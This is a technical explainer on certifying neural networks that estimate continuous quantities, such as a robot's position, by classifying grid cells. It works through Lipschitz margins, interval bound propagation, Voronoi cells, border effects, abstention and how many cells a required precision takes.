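# Certified robustness of neural networks by dividing the input space into cells and classifying the cells

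## What naming a cell can guarantee

Neural networks often estimate continuous quantities, such as the position of a robot or the angle of a camera. A network can output the numbers directly, which is called regression. Alternatively, a designer can divide the quantity's range into finitely many cells and train the network to output the label of the cell that contains the true value, which makes the task classification. If someone proves that the label is correct for every input in some set, the size of the cell bounds the error of the estimate on that set. This approach has no settled name or founding paper. Its parts come from neural network verification (proving statements about a trained network's outputs), work on classifiers that withstand small changes to their input, and control engineering.

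Some of the vocabulary comes from *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019), which uses it to define a correct output. The *state* is the true condition of the world that matters for the task, and the *state space* is the set of all states the guarantee is meant to cover. The *observation process* is the rule that turns a state into the network's input, for example a camera forming an image. One state may produce several inputs, because the light changes or the sensor is noisy. The paper calls an input *feasible* if some state in the state space can produce it. Most inputs are not feasible. For example, a picture of random grey dots has the right format for the network, but a camera pointed at a road will never produce it.

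### A robot in a room

Suppose a robot stands in a room 10 m by 10 m, and a camera on the ceiling photographs the floor. The state is the robot's position, a pair of coordinates between 0 and 10. An engineer wants to estimate it to within 0.5 m in each coordinate. This largest allowed error is the *precision*, written ε.

The engineer draws grid lines 1 m apart, making ten columns and ten rows, or 100 cells, each with its own label. The network computes a score for each cell and outputs the label with the highest score. The estimate is the centre of that cell. If the robot is at (2.3, 7.1), the correct cell spans 2 to 3 m in one direction and 7 to 8 m in the other. Its centre is (2.5, 7.5), so the errors are 0.2 m and 0.4 m. Every point in a cell is within 0.5 m of the centre in each coordinate, so a correct label always gives the required precision. A robot on or near a grid line raises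 a separate problem, about which label the network can be expected to give.

*MAPLE-RF* (2026), for example, uses an estimator of this form to locate radio transmitters. A network assigns a probability to each cell of a fixed grid, and the estimate is a representative point of the most probable cell. A high probability is only an output of the network and doesn't prove anything about where the transmitter is, so a guarantee requires a proof about the network.

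Measuring the error coordinate by coordinate uses the *infinity norm*, which is the largest absolute value among a vector's coordinates. The error above has size 0.4 in this norm. All points within a given radius of a centre, measured in this norm, form an infinity-norm ball, which is a square in the plane and a cube in three dimensions, with sides parallel to the axes. Each cell of the room is such a ball, with radius 0.5 m. In straight-line distance, the corners of a cell are about 0.71 m from its centre.

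The same norm also measures changes to the image, in different units. A picture of 32 by 32 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is a point with 1,024 coordinates. A *perturbation radius* r of 0.01 allows every pixel to change simultaneously by up to 0.01. Here r is a brightness and ε is a length, and no general rule converts one to the other, because how much the picture changes when the robot rolls 10 cm depends on the camera, the floor and the light.

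### Stable, correct, and correct everywhere

Three different claims can stand behind the word "guarantee" here, and they are easy to confuse.

The weakest guarantee is local stability, which holds for an image if the network gives the same label to every image within distance r of it. A *certified radius* is a distance for which someone has proved this. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct, and that a network that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

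Suppose the robot in the room is at (2.3, 7.1), a lamp throws a glare on the floor beside it, and most of the training pictures with such a glare came from the far corner. The network outputs the cell centred on (6.5, 1.5). A certificate with radius 0.01 may be valid for this picture, but the estimate is still off by 4.2 m in one coordinate and 5.6 m in the other, both for this picture and for every other picture the certificate covers. Similarly, a network that outputs the label of one corner cell for every input is stable at every image and for every radius, but it is right in only one cell out of a hundred.

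Local correctness also requires that the label at the centre of the ball be true, which an experimenter can check by measuring the robot's position. The proof then guarantees that, for every picture within r of the original, the estimate lies within 0.5 m of where the robot was when the camera took the original. This covers sensor noise and slightly dimmer light, as long as no pixel changes by more than r, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a robot that has moved. Yang and Rinard object that robustness proofs have a label only for the centre of each ball, so nothing specifies the right output for the other inputs in it. One can reasonably assume that noise leaves the right label unchanged, but a nearby picture taken from 20 cm further on may belong in a different cell, in which case giving it the same label is an error.

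In practice, local correctness can be checked only for images with a known answer. Once the robot is driving around, nobody measures its position. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If a network labels 940 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and 870 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.01, its certified accuracy at that radius is 87%. The other 70 correct predictions may be fragile, or the proof method may have been too weak to certify them, so 87% is a lower bound on the share of test pictures whose predictions are both correct and stable at that radius.

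Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this number. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The accuracies were almost identical, around 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, with a perturbation radius of 0.007. On average it proved stability for 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Ten networks of one architecture are a small sample, but the variation is so large that an engineer should certify the exact network that will go into the robot, not one trained with a different seed.

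The strongest claim is correctness over the whole state space, which means that the network correctly labels every picture the camera can take of a robot at any position in the room. Even 100% certified accuracy does not imply this, because a test set is finite and the room contains infinitely many positions. A proof has to handle whole sets of pictures at once and cover every position. Yang and Rinard gave such a proof for a network that takes pictures from a simulated road camera and outputs numbers rather than labels. They use cells only to organise the proof, though an appendix adapts the method to classifiers.

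### Why a finite set of labels helps

Yang and Rinard bounded the error of a network that outputs numbers, so a guarantee doesn't require cells. One reason to use them is that certification is well established for classifiers but less explored for regression, as Zhang and Frank (2026) report in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*. They also note that some earlier work divided a continuous output into discrete values in order to use methods built for classifiers.

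A classifier also has less to prove. For regression, the proof must limit how far the output itself can move. The scores of a classifier may drift a good deal without harm, provided the leading score stays in the lead. What counts is the *margin*, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, together with the *Lipschitz constant* L of the scores, which is the most they can change per unit change of the input. (The label itself has no such constant, because it jumps at the boundary between two classes.) With both changes measured in the infinity norm, the argument takes three steps:

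1. If no pixel changes by more than r, no score changes by more than L × r.
2. In the worst case the leading score falls by that amount while a rival rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most 2 × L × r.
3. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is smaller than the margin divided by 2L.

That quotient is a certified radius, which Brau and colleagues give as a special case of a theorem that also covers other norms. Suppose the right cell in the room scores 4, the runner-up scores 1, and L is 100. The certified radius is (4 − 1) / (2 × 100) = 0.015, enough to cover the r of 0.01 above. If the engineer can only show that L is at most 1,000, the certified radius for the same network drops to 0.0015, which is too small. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a bound on L with little computation, but Brau and colleagues warn that this bound is usually far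 too pessimistic.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a variant of the margin as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The gap is negative whenever the network is wrong, so a positive radius computed from it certifies that the label is correct. This margin can be computed only where the true class is known.

The last advantage is that once the label is proved right, the error is known to be at most half the width of the cell, without further analysis of the network. The disadvantage is that a failed proof about a classifier gives no useful error bound. A proof about a regression network that fails to establish a bound of 0.5 m may still establish one of 0.7 m. If the proof of a label fails, the estimate could in principle be the centre of a corner cell while the robot stands against the opposite wall,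 9.5 m away.

### Intervals through one neuron

The other common source of certificates is *bound propagation*, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes as a key ingredient of the best current verification methods. Bound propagation takes a box of inputs, meaning an interval for each coordinate, and computes layer by layer a range that contains every output the network can give on that box. An infinity-norm ball is already a box, which is one reason the norm is so popular in this field. The simplest version of bound propagation keeps only one interval per neuron.

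For example, suppose a neuron has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, with a perturbation radius of 0.04, so x₁ lies in [0.46, 0.54] and x₂ in [0.16, 0.24]. The neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The smallest z is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, which combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂ because x₂ has a negative weight. The largest z is 1.08 − 0.48 = 0.60. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output y, which is [0.20, 0.60]. If two cells, A and B, have the scores y + 1 and y + 0.5, then score A lies in [1.20, 1.60] and score B in [0.70, 1.10]. The lowest possible score for A is higher than the highest possible score for B, which proves that the label is A for every input in the box.

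The same calculation fails with a radius of 0.1. Then z lies in [−0.1, 0.9], the ReLU turns this into [0, 0.9], score A lies in [1.0, 1.9] and score B in [0.5, 1.4]. These intervals overlap even though A exceeds B by exactly 0.5 at every input and the label therefore never changes. They overlap because A is lowest and B highest at different values of y, and separate intervals don't reflect that both scores contain the same y. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but the interval method returns [−1, 1] for inputs between 0 and 1.

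The margin formula does no better here. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the weights contribute 2 + 3, so L is 5. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, the same radius at which interval bounds stop working. In this tiny network, subtracting B from A before computing any bounds repairs the proof, because y cancels. In a deep network, the bounds on the earlier layers have already lost such relations by the time the scores are computed. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats this loss as a trade-off against speed. Exact methods exist, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. When interval bounds fail, the label may change somewhere in the box, or the bounds may be too loose.

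### Cells and linear regions

The neuron above also divides its input space into regions, although nobody chose them. Its output is zero on one side of the line 2x₁ = 3x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂ on the other. Every ReLU network divides its input space this way into flat-sided regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with a small two-input example, in which three neurons in the first layer produce seven regions and a single neuron in the second layer cuts six of them in two, making thirteen. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and computing them all exactly is infeasible for most networks.

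Mathematicians also call these linear regions cells, but they are different from the squares on the floor of the room. The engineer fixes the squares, which divide the state space, before training, while the linear regions divide the space of images and shift whenever training changes the weights. A single label usually covers many linear regions, and a boundary between two labels can pass through the interior of a region.

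Verification tools often make their own division, splitting a box of inputs into smaller boxes and bounding the network's output on each, because approximate bounds tend to tighten as the input set shrinks (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*). These boxes are used only in the proof, and the network has no labels for them. Their width limits the error of an estimate only if the proof also works out which states can produce the inputs in each box.

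## How to lay out the cells and handle their borders

Square cells are convenient for the floor of the room because one width suits both coordinates, but other tasks call for other shapes. The shape determines how hard it is to find the cell containing a state, measure the state's distance from a border, and bound the error of the reported centre.

### Grids, boxes and nearest centres

On a grid of cubes with width w, dividing each coordinate by w and rounding down gives the cell, the remainder gives the distance to the borders, and the centre is at most w/2 away in any coordinate. *Divide&Classify* (Trivigno, Berton and colleagues, 2023) uses such a grid to locate photographs taken in San Francisco. The grid has more than 113,000 squares, each 20 m wide, and the answer is the centre of the predicted square. An answer counts as correct if it is within 25 m of the true location. The corners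 of a square are 14.1 m from its centre, so a correct label always passes. The paper does not prove anything about the network's labels.

Cubic cells don't make sense when the coordinates have different units. If the robot's state includes its heading, an engineer may want the position to within 0.5 m and the heading to within 5 degrees, which calls for cells of 1 m by 1 m by 10 degrees. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) also uses a separate cell width for each coordinate, though it uses the cells to compute a controller and has no network that classifies them. Dividing every coordinate by its tolerance turns the boxes back into cubes, so results about cubes still apply. Noise has to be rescaled in the same way, so an error of 0.1 m and an error of 1 degree both become 0.2.

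Cell widths can also depend on how hard the proof is in each region. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) divides the starting states of a camera-controlled system into boxes and tries to determine for each box whether the system meets its specification. Large boxes often give bounds too loose to decide this, while small boxes waste computation in regions where a large box would have been enough. The method therefore splits only the undecided boxes. If a box is undecided because its bounds are loose, the method splits it along the coordinate through which the camera loosens them most. Splitting these boxes takes only computing time because they exist only in the proof, whereas splitting a cell that serves as a label requires retraining the network.

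Some designers vary the size of the cells. *PlaNet* (Weyand and colleagues, 2016), an early system that located photographs by choosing among cells, divided the globe into 26,263 cells, with smaller ones where photographs were plentiful. The error bound then differs from cell to cell, and the largest cell limits the guarantee for the whole space. *CPlaNet* (Seo and colleagues, 2018) overlays several coarse maps with different borders and scores the small regions where their cells intersect. In the room, two 1 m grids shifted against each other by half a metre would give regions 0.5 m wide. This reduces the number of labels but keeps the borders of both grids.

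A designer can place centres and assign each state to the nearest one instead of drawing borders, which produces regions called *Voronoi cells*. These are the same cubes as before if the centres form a regular grid, and otherwise their shapes depend on where the centres are. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) uses Voronoi cells to subdivide administrative districts with too many photographs. In *Tessellating The Earth* (Cher, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), the centres move during training, but the network turns coordinates into features for other models and does not output a cell. For a certificate, the centres must stay fixed after training.

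Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, worked out what is easy to check about such cells. If "nearest" refers to straight-line distance, the border between two centres is flat, and a formula gives the infinity-norm distance from a point z to it:

(|z − b|² − |z − a|²) / (2 × the sum of the coordinate differences between a and b)

In this formula, a is the centre of the cell that contains z, b is a rival centre, the bars stand for straight-line distance, and differences are taken as positive. For the robot at (2.3, 7.1), the closest rival of (2.5, 7.5) is (2.5, 6.5). The formula gives (0.40 − 0.20) / (2 × 1) = 0.1, which is the distance to the grid line at 7 m. The smallest such value over all rivals is the exact distance within which the label cannot change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) describes the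 same quantity as the distance to the nearest Voronoi cell with a different label.

Exact checking becomes NP-hard when the classifier compares infinity-norm distances and a label may have many centres. A cell classifier avoids this case because it has one centre per label, and the work for each pair of centres grows linearly with the number of dimensions, at least in an unbounded space. Voráček and Hein also give a quick lower bound that needs only the triangle inequality. It is half the difference between the distance to the nearest centre with a different label and the distance to the cell's own centre. In the room example, this is (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.1, as before.

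The size of an irregular cell is harder to find because the point farthest from the centre is a corner, and a cell in many dimensions can have a huge number of corners. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) cites a bound for the closely related Delaunay triangulation, by which 100 centres in six dimensions can produce on the order of a million corners. The paper also notes that cells need not be convex when distance is not measured in a straight line. In the infinity norm, every point in an area can be equally far from two centres. For example, (0.5, 5) is 5 away from both (0, 0) and (2, 0), and every point close to it is also equally far from both. A regular grid has none of these difficulties, so an irregular layout needs a good reason, such as very uneven data.

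### The share of states that can keep an exact label

Near the border of a cell of any shape, a tiny change of state can change the correct label. The effect of this is easiest to calculate for a network that receives the state directly, such as the robot's coordinates measured by a positioning system with an error of up to r in each coordinate. The state and input then have the same units, so r can be compared with w.

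In one dimension, let a cell run from 0 to w. A state x keeps its exact label under every perturbation up to r only if x − r and x + r both lie in the cell. This leaves the states between r and w − r, a share of 1 − 2r/w. In d dimensions every coordinate has to meet this condition. If the states are spread uniformly, the share that can keep an exact label is

(1 − 2r/w)^d

With cells 1 m wide and r = 0.1 m, this is 64% in two dimensions and about 26% in six, the number of dimensions needed to describe a drone's position and orientation. The formula ignores the fact that cells at the outer edge of the space have no neighbors beyond it, so the true figure for the room's 100 squares is slightly higher, about 67%.

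A network cannot beat this limit by placing its label boundaries off the grid lines. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two points with different labels, each stable within a distance r, must be more than 2r apart. We can pair each state less than 2r to the left of a grid line with the state exactly 2r to the right of that state. The two belong in different cells, so at most one of them can be both correctly labelled and stable within r. The states that fail around each grid line therefore cover a total length of at least 2r. In d dimensions, the pairs become groups of up to 2^d states around a corner, and at most one state in each group can meet both conditions. Adding up the states that fail gives the same formula, provided the cells are at least 4r wide.

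The formula therefore gives a ceiling on certified accuracy for every network, however well trained, and a low score on a fine grid may be due more to the grid than to the network. Widening the cells raises the ceiling only slowly in high dimensions. With six dimensions and r = 0.1 m, a ceiling of 99% requires cells about 120 m wide.

For a camera the percentages are different, because r is then a change in brightness, but the conflict remains. Pictures taken just either side of a grid line are normally almost identical, yet their correct labels differ. Trivigno and colleagues found that this gave the network contradictory corrections during training. They split the map among four classifiers so that no two cells of the same classifier touch. On the harder of two test sets, their system placed 61.0% of photographs within 25 m, against at most 27.4% for four earlier cell-based methods. Part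 of the gain comes from a different training objective, since the four classifiers reached only 48.2% with the usual one. The final answer is the most confident cell across all four classifiers, so the system must still choose between neighbouring cells when it is in use.

### Why a changed label can be harmless

Suppose the robot stands 2.95 m from the left wall and the positioning system reports 3.04 m. The network wrongly outputs the cell from 3 to 4 m, which gives an estimate of 3.5 m. A test of exact labels counts this as a failure, although the error of 0.55 m is only slightly larger than the 0.45 m for the correct cell, the smallest error this grid allows.

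The general bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let s be the spacing between neighbouring centres, which equals w on an ordinary grid.

1. The measured position is within r of the true one.
2. A nearest-centre classifier names a centre within s/2 of the measured position.
3. That centre is therefore within s/2 + r of the true position.

This holds for every state, including those on a border. A required precision ε is guaranteed if s/2 + r ≤ ε, or equivalently s ≤ 2(ε − r). For ε = 0.5 m and r = 0.1 m, the centres may be up to 0.8 m apart, compared with 1 m when r = 0, which requires somewhat more cells.

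A finer grid reduces s/2 but not r, and no method can guarantee an error below r. If the system reports 3.00 m, the robot may be at 2.90 m or 3.10 m, and any single answer is at least 0.1 m away from one of them. The grid therefore adds at most s/2 to the unavoidable error r.

Training never places the border exactly halfway between two centres, so a proof must allow the network to switch labels anywhere in a strip around the halfway line. If the network sometimes names a centre up to s/2 + a from its input, the same argument gives an error of at most s/2 + a + r. With centres 0.6 m apart, an engineer who needs an error of at most 0.5 m can tolerate a = 0.1 m, which makes the strip 0.2 m wide.

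Certificates for regression limit how far the output moves, so they already include this kind of tolerance. Zhang and Frank certify a smoothed network, whose output is an average over many randomly perturbed copies of the input.

### Cells that overlap

The bound s/2 + r is equivalent to a guarantee that the label is always correct, provided we extend every cell by r on all sides and keep the centres fixed. This changes the definition of a correct label but not the network. With s = 0.8 m and r = 0.1 m, each extended cell is 1 m wide and overlaps its neighbours by 0.2 m. A state in an overlap has two correct labels, or up to four near a corner where four cells meet. For any measurement error up to r, the nearest-centre classifier returns an extended cell that contains the true state, because the measured state lies in the original cell and the true state is at most r away.

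Control engineers had already met this problem. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) design controllers that receive only the label of a cell. They point out that if measurements can be off by any amount, some states can produce more than one label, so a method that assumes one label per state is bound to fail under noise. They therefore use a *cover*, a collection of sets that together contain every state and may overlap, and require the controller to work with every label the measurement might produce. Their result does not involve neural networks.

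Overlapping cells also appear in trained networks, though without certificates. *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry* (Mousavian and colleagues, 2016) estimates the orientation of a car by dividing the circle into overlapping bins. The network classifies the angle into a bin, then uses regression to predict an offset within it. *SoK* (2021), a survey of ways to represent vehicle orientation, describes a version with two bins and a total overlap of 10%. For an angle in the overlap, the training target is a confidence of 0.5 for each bin.

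Haas and colleagues get a similar effect without overlapping cells. They give each cell a target value that falls as its centre gets farther from the photograph's location, relative to the centre of the cell containing that location. If a photograph was taken 100 km from the centre of its own cell and 101 km from the centre of the next, the targets for those cells are 1 and about 0.99. These targets avoid penalizing the network for near misses, but they don't guarantee anything about its output.

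### Abstaining, or accepting a neighbour

A designer who wants single, exact labels can let the network decline to answer near a border. Leino and colleagues observe that no nontrivial classifier can be stable at every point, and they add an extra output that means "reject". To compute its score, they take each rival class's score, add the most that class could gain on the leader if the input changed by r, and keep the highest result. If every score has the same Lipschitz constant L, the network answers only when its margin exceeds 2 × L × r, the same condition that gave the certified radius earlier. With L = 100 and r = 0.01, it answers if the two best scores are 4 and 1 but abstains if they are 4 and 2.5.

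Abstaining near borders reduces the maximum error of the remaining answers. If the measured position is more than r from every border, the true position must be in the same cell, so the error is at most w/2 instead of w/2 + r. In the example with 1 m cells, this lowers the maximum error by 0.1 m. However, even a perfect network abstains on about 36% of uniformly spread measurements in two dimensions and 74% in six. A robot parked on a grid line may get no answer until it moves.

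Leino and colleagues hope that only inputs unlike the real data will fall into the rejected zone. That is plausible for handwritten digits, since few people write a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8. It cannot work for the robot's position, because the robot can stand anywhere and the borders run through places it visits.

The other remedy is to accept an adjacent cell. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the designer list groups of labels that the network may confuse. A certificate then proves that a set of top-scoring labels stays the same within distance r and that all belong to one permitted group. They tested this on satellite pictures of ten kinds of land use, where highways and rivers can look alike. The standard method could not certify 20.4% of the pictures. Allowing confusion with highways and rivers reduced this to 17.0%, and adding two kinds of cropland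 reduced it to 15.1%. None of their experiments used cells of a continuous quantity, but the cells that meet at a corner of a grid would form a natural group.

On a grid, this tolerance requires smaller cells for the same precision. If the robot is at the left edge of the cell from 2 to 3 m and the network predicts the cell from 3 to 4 m, the estimate is 3.5 m and the error is 1.5 m. In general, the centre of an adjacent cell can be 1.5w from the true position. A precision of 0.5 m therefore requires cells a third of a metre wide, whereas the nearest-centre bound allowed 0.8 m. For the 20 m squares of San Francisco, 1.5w is 30 m, so a neighbouring square does not always pass the 25 m test.

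There are two ways to reduce the waste. If a certificate proves that the true cell is one of two neighbours, the system can report a point on their shared border, which reduces the worst-case error from 1.5w to w. A better method is to make the list of acceptable labels depend on the state, so that a neighbour counts as correct only where the extended cells overlap. The verifier then has to show that every label off the list scores lower than at least one label on it, and the error bound returns to s/2 + r.

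### Voronoi cells in adversarial training

Voronoi cells have also been used in *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from examples that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. Normally the altered example must stay within a fixed distance of the original, which confines it to a ball around the original. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw two problems with this. Someone has to choose the distance, and if it is too large, balls around examples of different classes overlap, giving the points they share contradictory labels. Also, when the data lie on a thin sheet in a space of many dimensions, the balls cover only a tiny part of the space around the sheet.

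They replaced each ball with the Voronoi cell of the training example, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other example. The network does not identify which cell an input is in. In practice they used only the nearest examples from other classes as constraints and stopped altering an image when it was about to leave its cell. On MNIST their network kept 76.3% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.4, while a well-known earlier network, trained for changes of 0.3, fell to 2.6%. Retraining with the earlier method for changes of 0.4 raised its accuracy, averaged over all sizes of change, from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.81 for their network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the two methods tied at 0.29. Results of this kind do not certify robustness, and the tests used only two attacks, so stronger ones might have found more errors.

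Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, used the idea to measure robustness. They allow only changes that stay within the chosen distance and inside the example's Voronoi cell. Accuracy and robustness then don't conflict on the training data, because one example can never count as an altered version of another. The perfect classifier by this measure gives each input the label of the nearest training example. The result does not cover new inputs.

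This restriction would not solve the border problem for a robot. It rules out changes that cross a border, but a real measurement error can still cross one when the robot is close enough to the border.

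## How many cells a required precision takes

The bound s/2 + r on the error of a nearest-centre estimate also determines the number of cells. Let the state space be a cube of side R in d dimensions, and let ε limit the error in each coordinate. If the input is exact, neighbouring centres may be 2ε apart, so the number of cells is about

(R / 2ε)^d

If the measured state can be off by r in each coordinate, the spacing has to shrink to 2(ε − r), and the number rises to about

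(R / 2(ε − r))^d

Each axis must hold a whole number of cells, so the number per axis has to be rounded up before it is raised to the power d. The table applies the formulas to the room, where R is 10 m, and to a six-dimensional space whose rescaled coordinates each have the room's range and tolerance.

| Requirement | Cells per axis | Room (2 dimensions) | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 m, r = 0 | 10 | 100 | 10^6 |
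| ε = 0.05 m, r = 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| ε = 0.5 m, r = 0.1 m | 13 | 169 | about 4.8 million |

Making the precision ten times finer takes 100 times as many cells in the room and a million times as many in six dimensions. A small measurement error r increases the number of cells only slightly, but the number grows sharply as r approaches ε. With r = 0.45 m, a precision of 0.5 m takes 10,000 cells, as many as a precision of 0.05 m with a perfect sensor.

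### The fewest possible answers

No layout can use fewer cells than the grid. A single answer is within ε of the truth only for states in a cube of side 2ε around it, which has volume (2ε)^d. The cubes around all the answers must together cover the state space, which has volume R^d, so every scheme needs at least (R/(2ε))^d answers. This bound holds for cells of any shape and for any kind of network.

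A slightly different argument handles the rounding. A 10 × 10 grid of points spaced 1.11 m apart fits on the floor of the room. Any two points differ by more than 1 m in at least one coordinate, so no answer is within 0.5 m of both. Each point therefore needs its own answer, and 100 is the exact minimum.

With measurement error, the same reasoning applies to the readings. If r is 0.1 m, a reading of 5.0 m may come from any position between 4.9 and 5.1 m, so the answer must lie within 0.4 m of the reading. Readings at least 0.1 m from the walls fill a square of side 9.8 m. Since 9.8 / 0.8 is 12.25, each axis again needs 13 answers, so 169 is also a minimum.

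The limit applies only to systems with a finite list of answers. It does not apply to a regression network or to the car-orientation system of Mousavian and colleagues, which adds a continuous offset to the bin it selects.

Measuring the error as straight-line distance raises the count, because a cube's corners are farther from its centre than its sides are. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives the grid spacing for this case as 2ε/√d. In the room, a straight-line precision of 0.5 m requires 225 squares, each 0.71 m wide. In six dimensions it requires 25^6, or about 244 million, cells, compared with one million for the infinity norm. A cubic grid may use more cells than necessary here, since the volume argument with round balls only shows that at least 12.4 million answers are needed.

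### When the wanted output depends on the state

Often the task requires a quantity computed from the state, such as a steering angle. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the function that gives this quantity, rather than of the network's scores as before. If the system stores the correct output for the centre of each cell, a state at distance ρ from the centre gets an output with an error of at most L × ρ. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the cell radius must be at most ε/L, or ε/L − r if the measured state can be off by r.

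Suppose the right steering angle changes by at most 20 degrees per metre, and the engineer wants to know it to within 5 degrees. The cell radius is then 0.25 m, and covering the room takes 400 squares. With r = 0.1 m, the radius drops to 0.15 m and the number of squares rises to 1,156.

However, 400 cells do not require 400 labels. If the angle always lies between −30 and 30 degrees, the six labels −25, −15, −5, 5, 15 and 25 are enough, and many squares can share a label. The volume argument limits the number of different labels, so here it applies to the range of angles, not to the floor. Some quantities add cells without adding labels. If the lamp's brightness varies and a proof has to treat ten brightness ranges separately, it covers 1,000 combinations of position and brightness, but the position estimate still has 100 labels.

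A cell count can therefore mean the number of output labels, network parameters, training samples or separate checks in the proof.

### Labels and separate output heads

The number of labels is the easiest of these requirements to reduce. If the last hidden layer has 128 neurons, each label adds 128 weights and one constant. A million labels take 129 million parameters in the last layer alone, and 10^12 labels are infeasible.

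The usual remedy is to give each coordinate its own *output head*, a group of scores used to select one label. In the room, one head gives the column and another gives the row, which takes 10 + 10 labels instead of 10 × 10. In six dimensions, six heads with ten labels each can identify any of a million cells. The last layer then has 7,740 parameters, or 77,400 for the finer grid with 10^12 cells.

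The estimate is correct only if every head is correct, so its certified radius is the smallest of the heads' certified radii. If each of six heads has a certified accuracy of 99%, their combined accuracy may be as low as 94%. Separate heads can also combine parts of two plausible answers. If a picture could show either column 2, row 7 or column 7, row 2, the heads may output column 2, row 2, which is five cells away from both.

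Separate heads don't reduce the region of the state space that a proof must cover. The head for columns has to be right at all ten rows of each column, and the camera image changes from row to row. If the verifier can handle boxes no larger than 1 m by 1 m, it still has to check 100 boxes, or a million in six dimensions. The proof splits into d one-dimensional proofs only if the network receives the state directly and each head reads only its own coordinate. The number of checks is then also a sum rather than a product. A camera doesn't allow this, because most pixels depend on several coordinates.

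### How large the network has to be

A network that receives the state x directly can be small. It can find the nearest centre in straight-line distance by giving each centre c the score c · x − |c|²/2. The nearest centre has the highest score, because |x − c|² equals |x|² minus twice the score, and |x|² is the same for all centres. Scoring the 100 cells of the room this way takes 300 parameters, or 40 with separate heads.

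A network that receives pictures must first recover the state from them, and general theorems about this kind of task are much less encouraging. They distinguish the *ambient dimension*, the number of input coordinates, from the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which real inputs vary. For pictures from a ceiling camera with 1,024 pixels and fixed lighting, the ambient dimension is 1,024 and the intrinsic dimension is 2.

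Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied ReLU networks that separate two classes of points in a cube of side 1. The classes are at least 2γ apart, and the network must withstand perturbations of size cγ, where c is less than 1. A network with roughly (1/((1 − c)γ))^d parameters is enough for any such classes, where d is the number of input dimensions. They also proved that for some classes, the number of parameters required grows at least as fast as (1/(2γ))^((d−1)/6), even though a flat boundary separates them. With γ = 0.05 and 1,024 pixels, this lower bound is about 10^170, up to a constant factor.

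The proof of the lower bound starts from a grid of points on a flat sheet. Each point moves very slightly up or down, and the direction determines its class. For any pattern of ups and downs, the sheet separates the two classes perfectly. But a robust classifier must give each point the same label at its original position on the sheet as at its new one, so every pattern requires a network that reproduces it on the sheet. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and a small family of networks cannot produce every pattern on that many points. The result also assumes that no region holds far less probability than its size would suggest.

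If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension k, the exponent in the upper bound falls from d to about k log d. To prove this, Li and colleagues assume that the surface has a simple enough description and that perturbations stay on it. For the robot, a perturbation would have to turn one feasible picture into another, so the bound does not cover ordinary pixel noise. They also proved a lower bound that is exponential in k, but with k = 2, 1,024 pixels and γ = 0.05, it is below one parameter and therefore uninformative.

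None of these theorems determines how large a network must be to classify camera images into cells. The lower bounds concern the worst possible classes, and a grid of squares is far more regular than an arbitrary pattern of ups and downs. The upper bounds require a gap between classes, but neighbouring cells touch, so these bounds apply only if the designer leaves out a strip along each border or accepts either label there.

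### How many training samples reach every cell

If no training sample comes from a cell, the data contain no example of its label. Suppose a robot visits K cells with equal probability and records M independent pictures. The chance that all M pictures miss one particular cell is (1 − 1/K)^M. Adding this up over the cells shows that the chance of missing at least one is at most

K (1 − 1/K)^M

If samples are equally likely to fall in any cell, 917 samples bring the probability of missing at least one of 100 cells below 1%. For 10,000 cells it takes about 138,000 samples, and for a million cells about 18.4 million. The number of samples per cell grows slowly, from 9 to 18, so nearly all of the increase comes from the number of cells. More samples are needed when the robot visits some cells less often than others. If it enters a corner cell once in 10,000 pictures, reaching that cell alone with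 99% probability takes about 46,000 samples. An engineer who can place the robot freely avoids the problem by taking one picture per cell.

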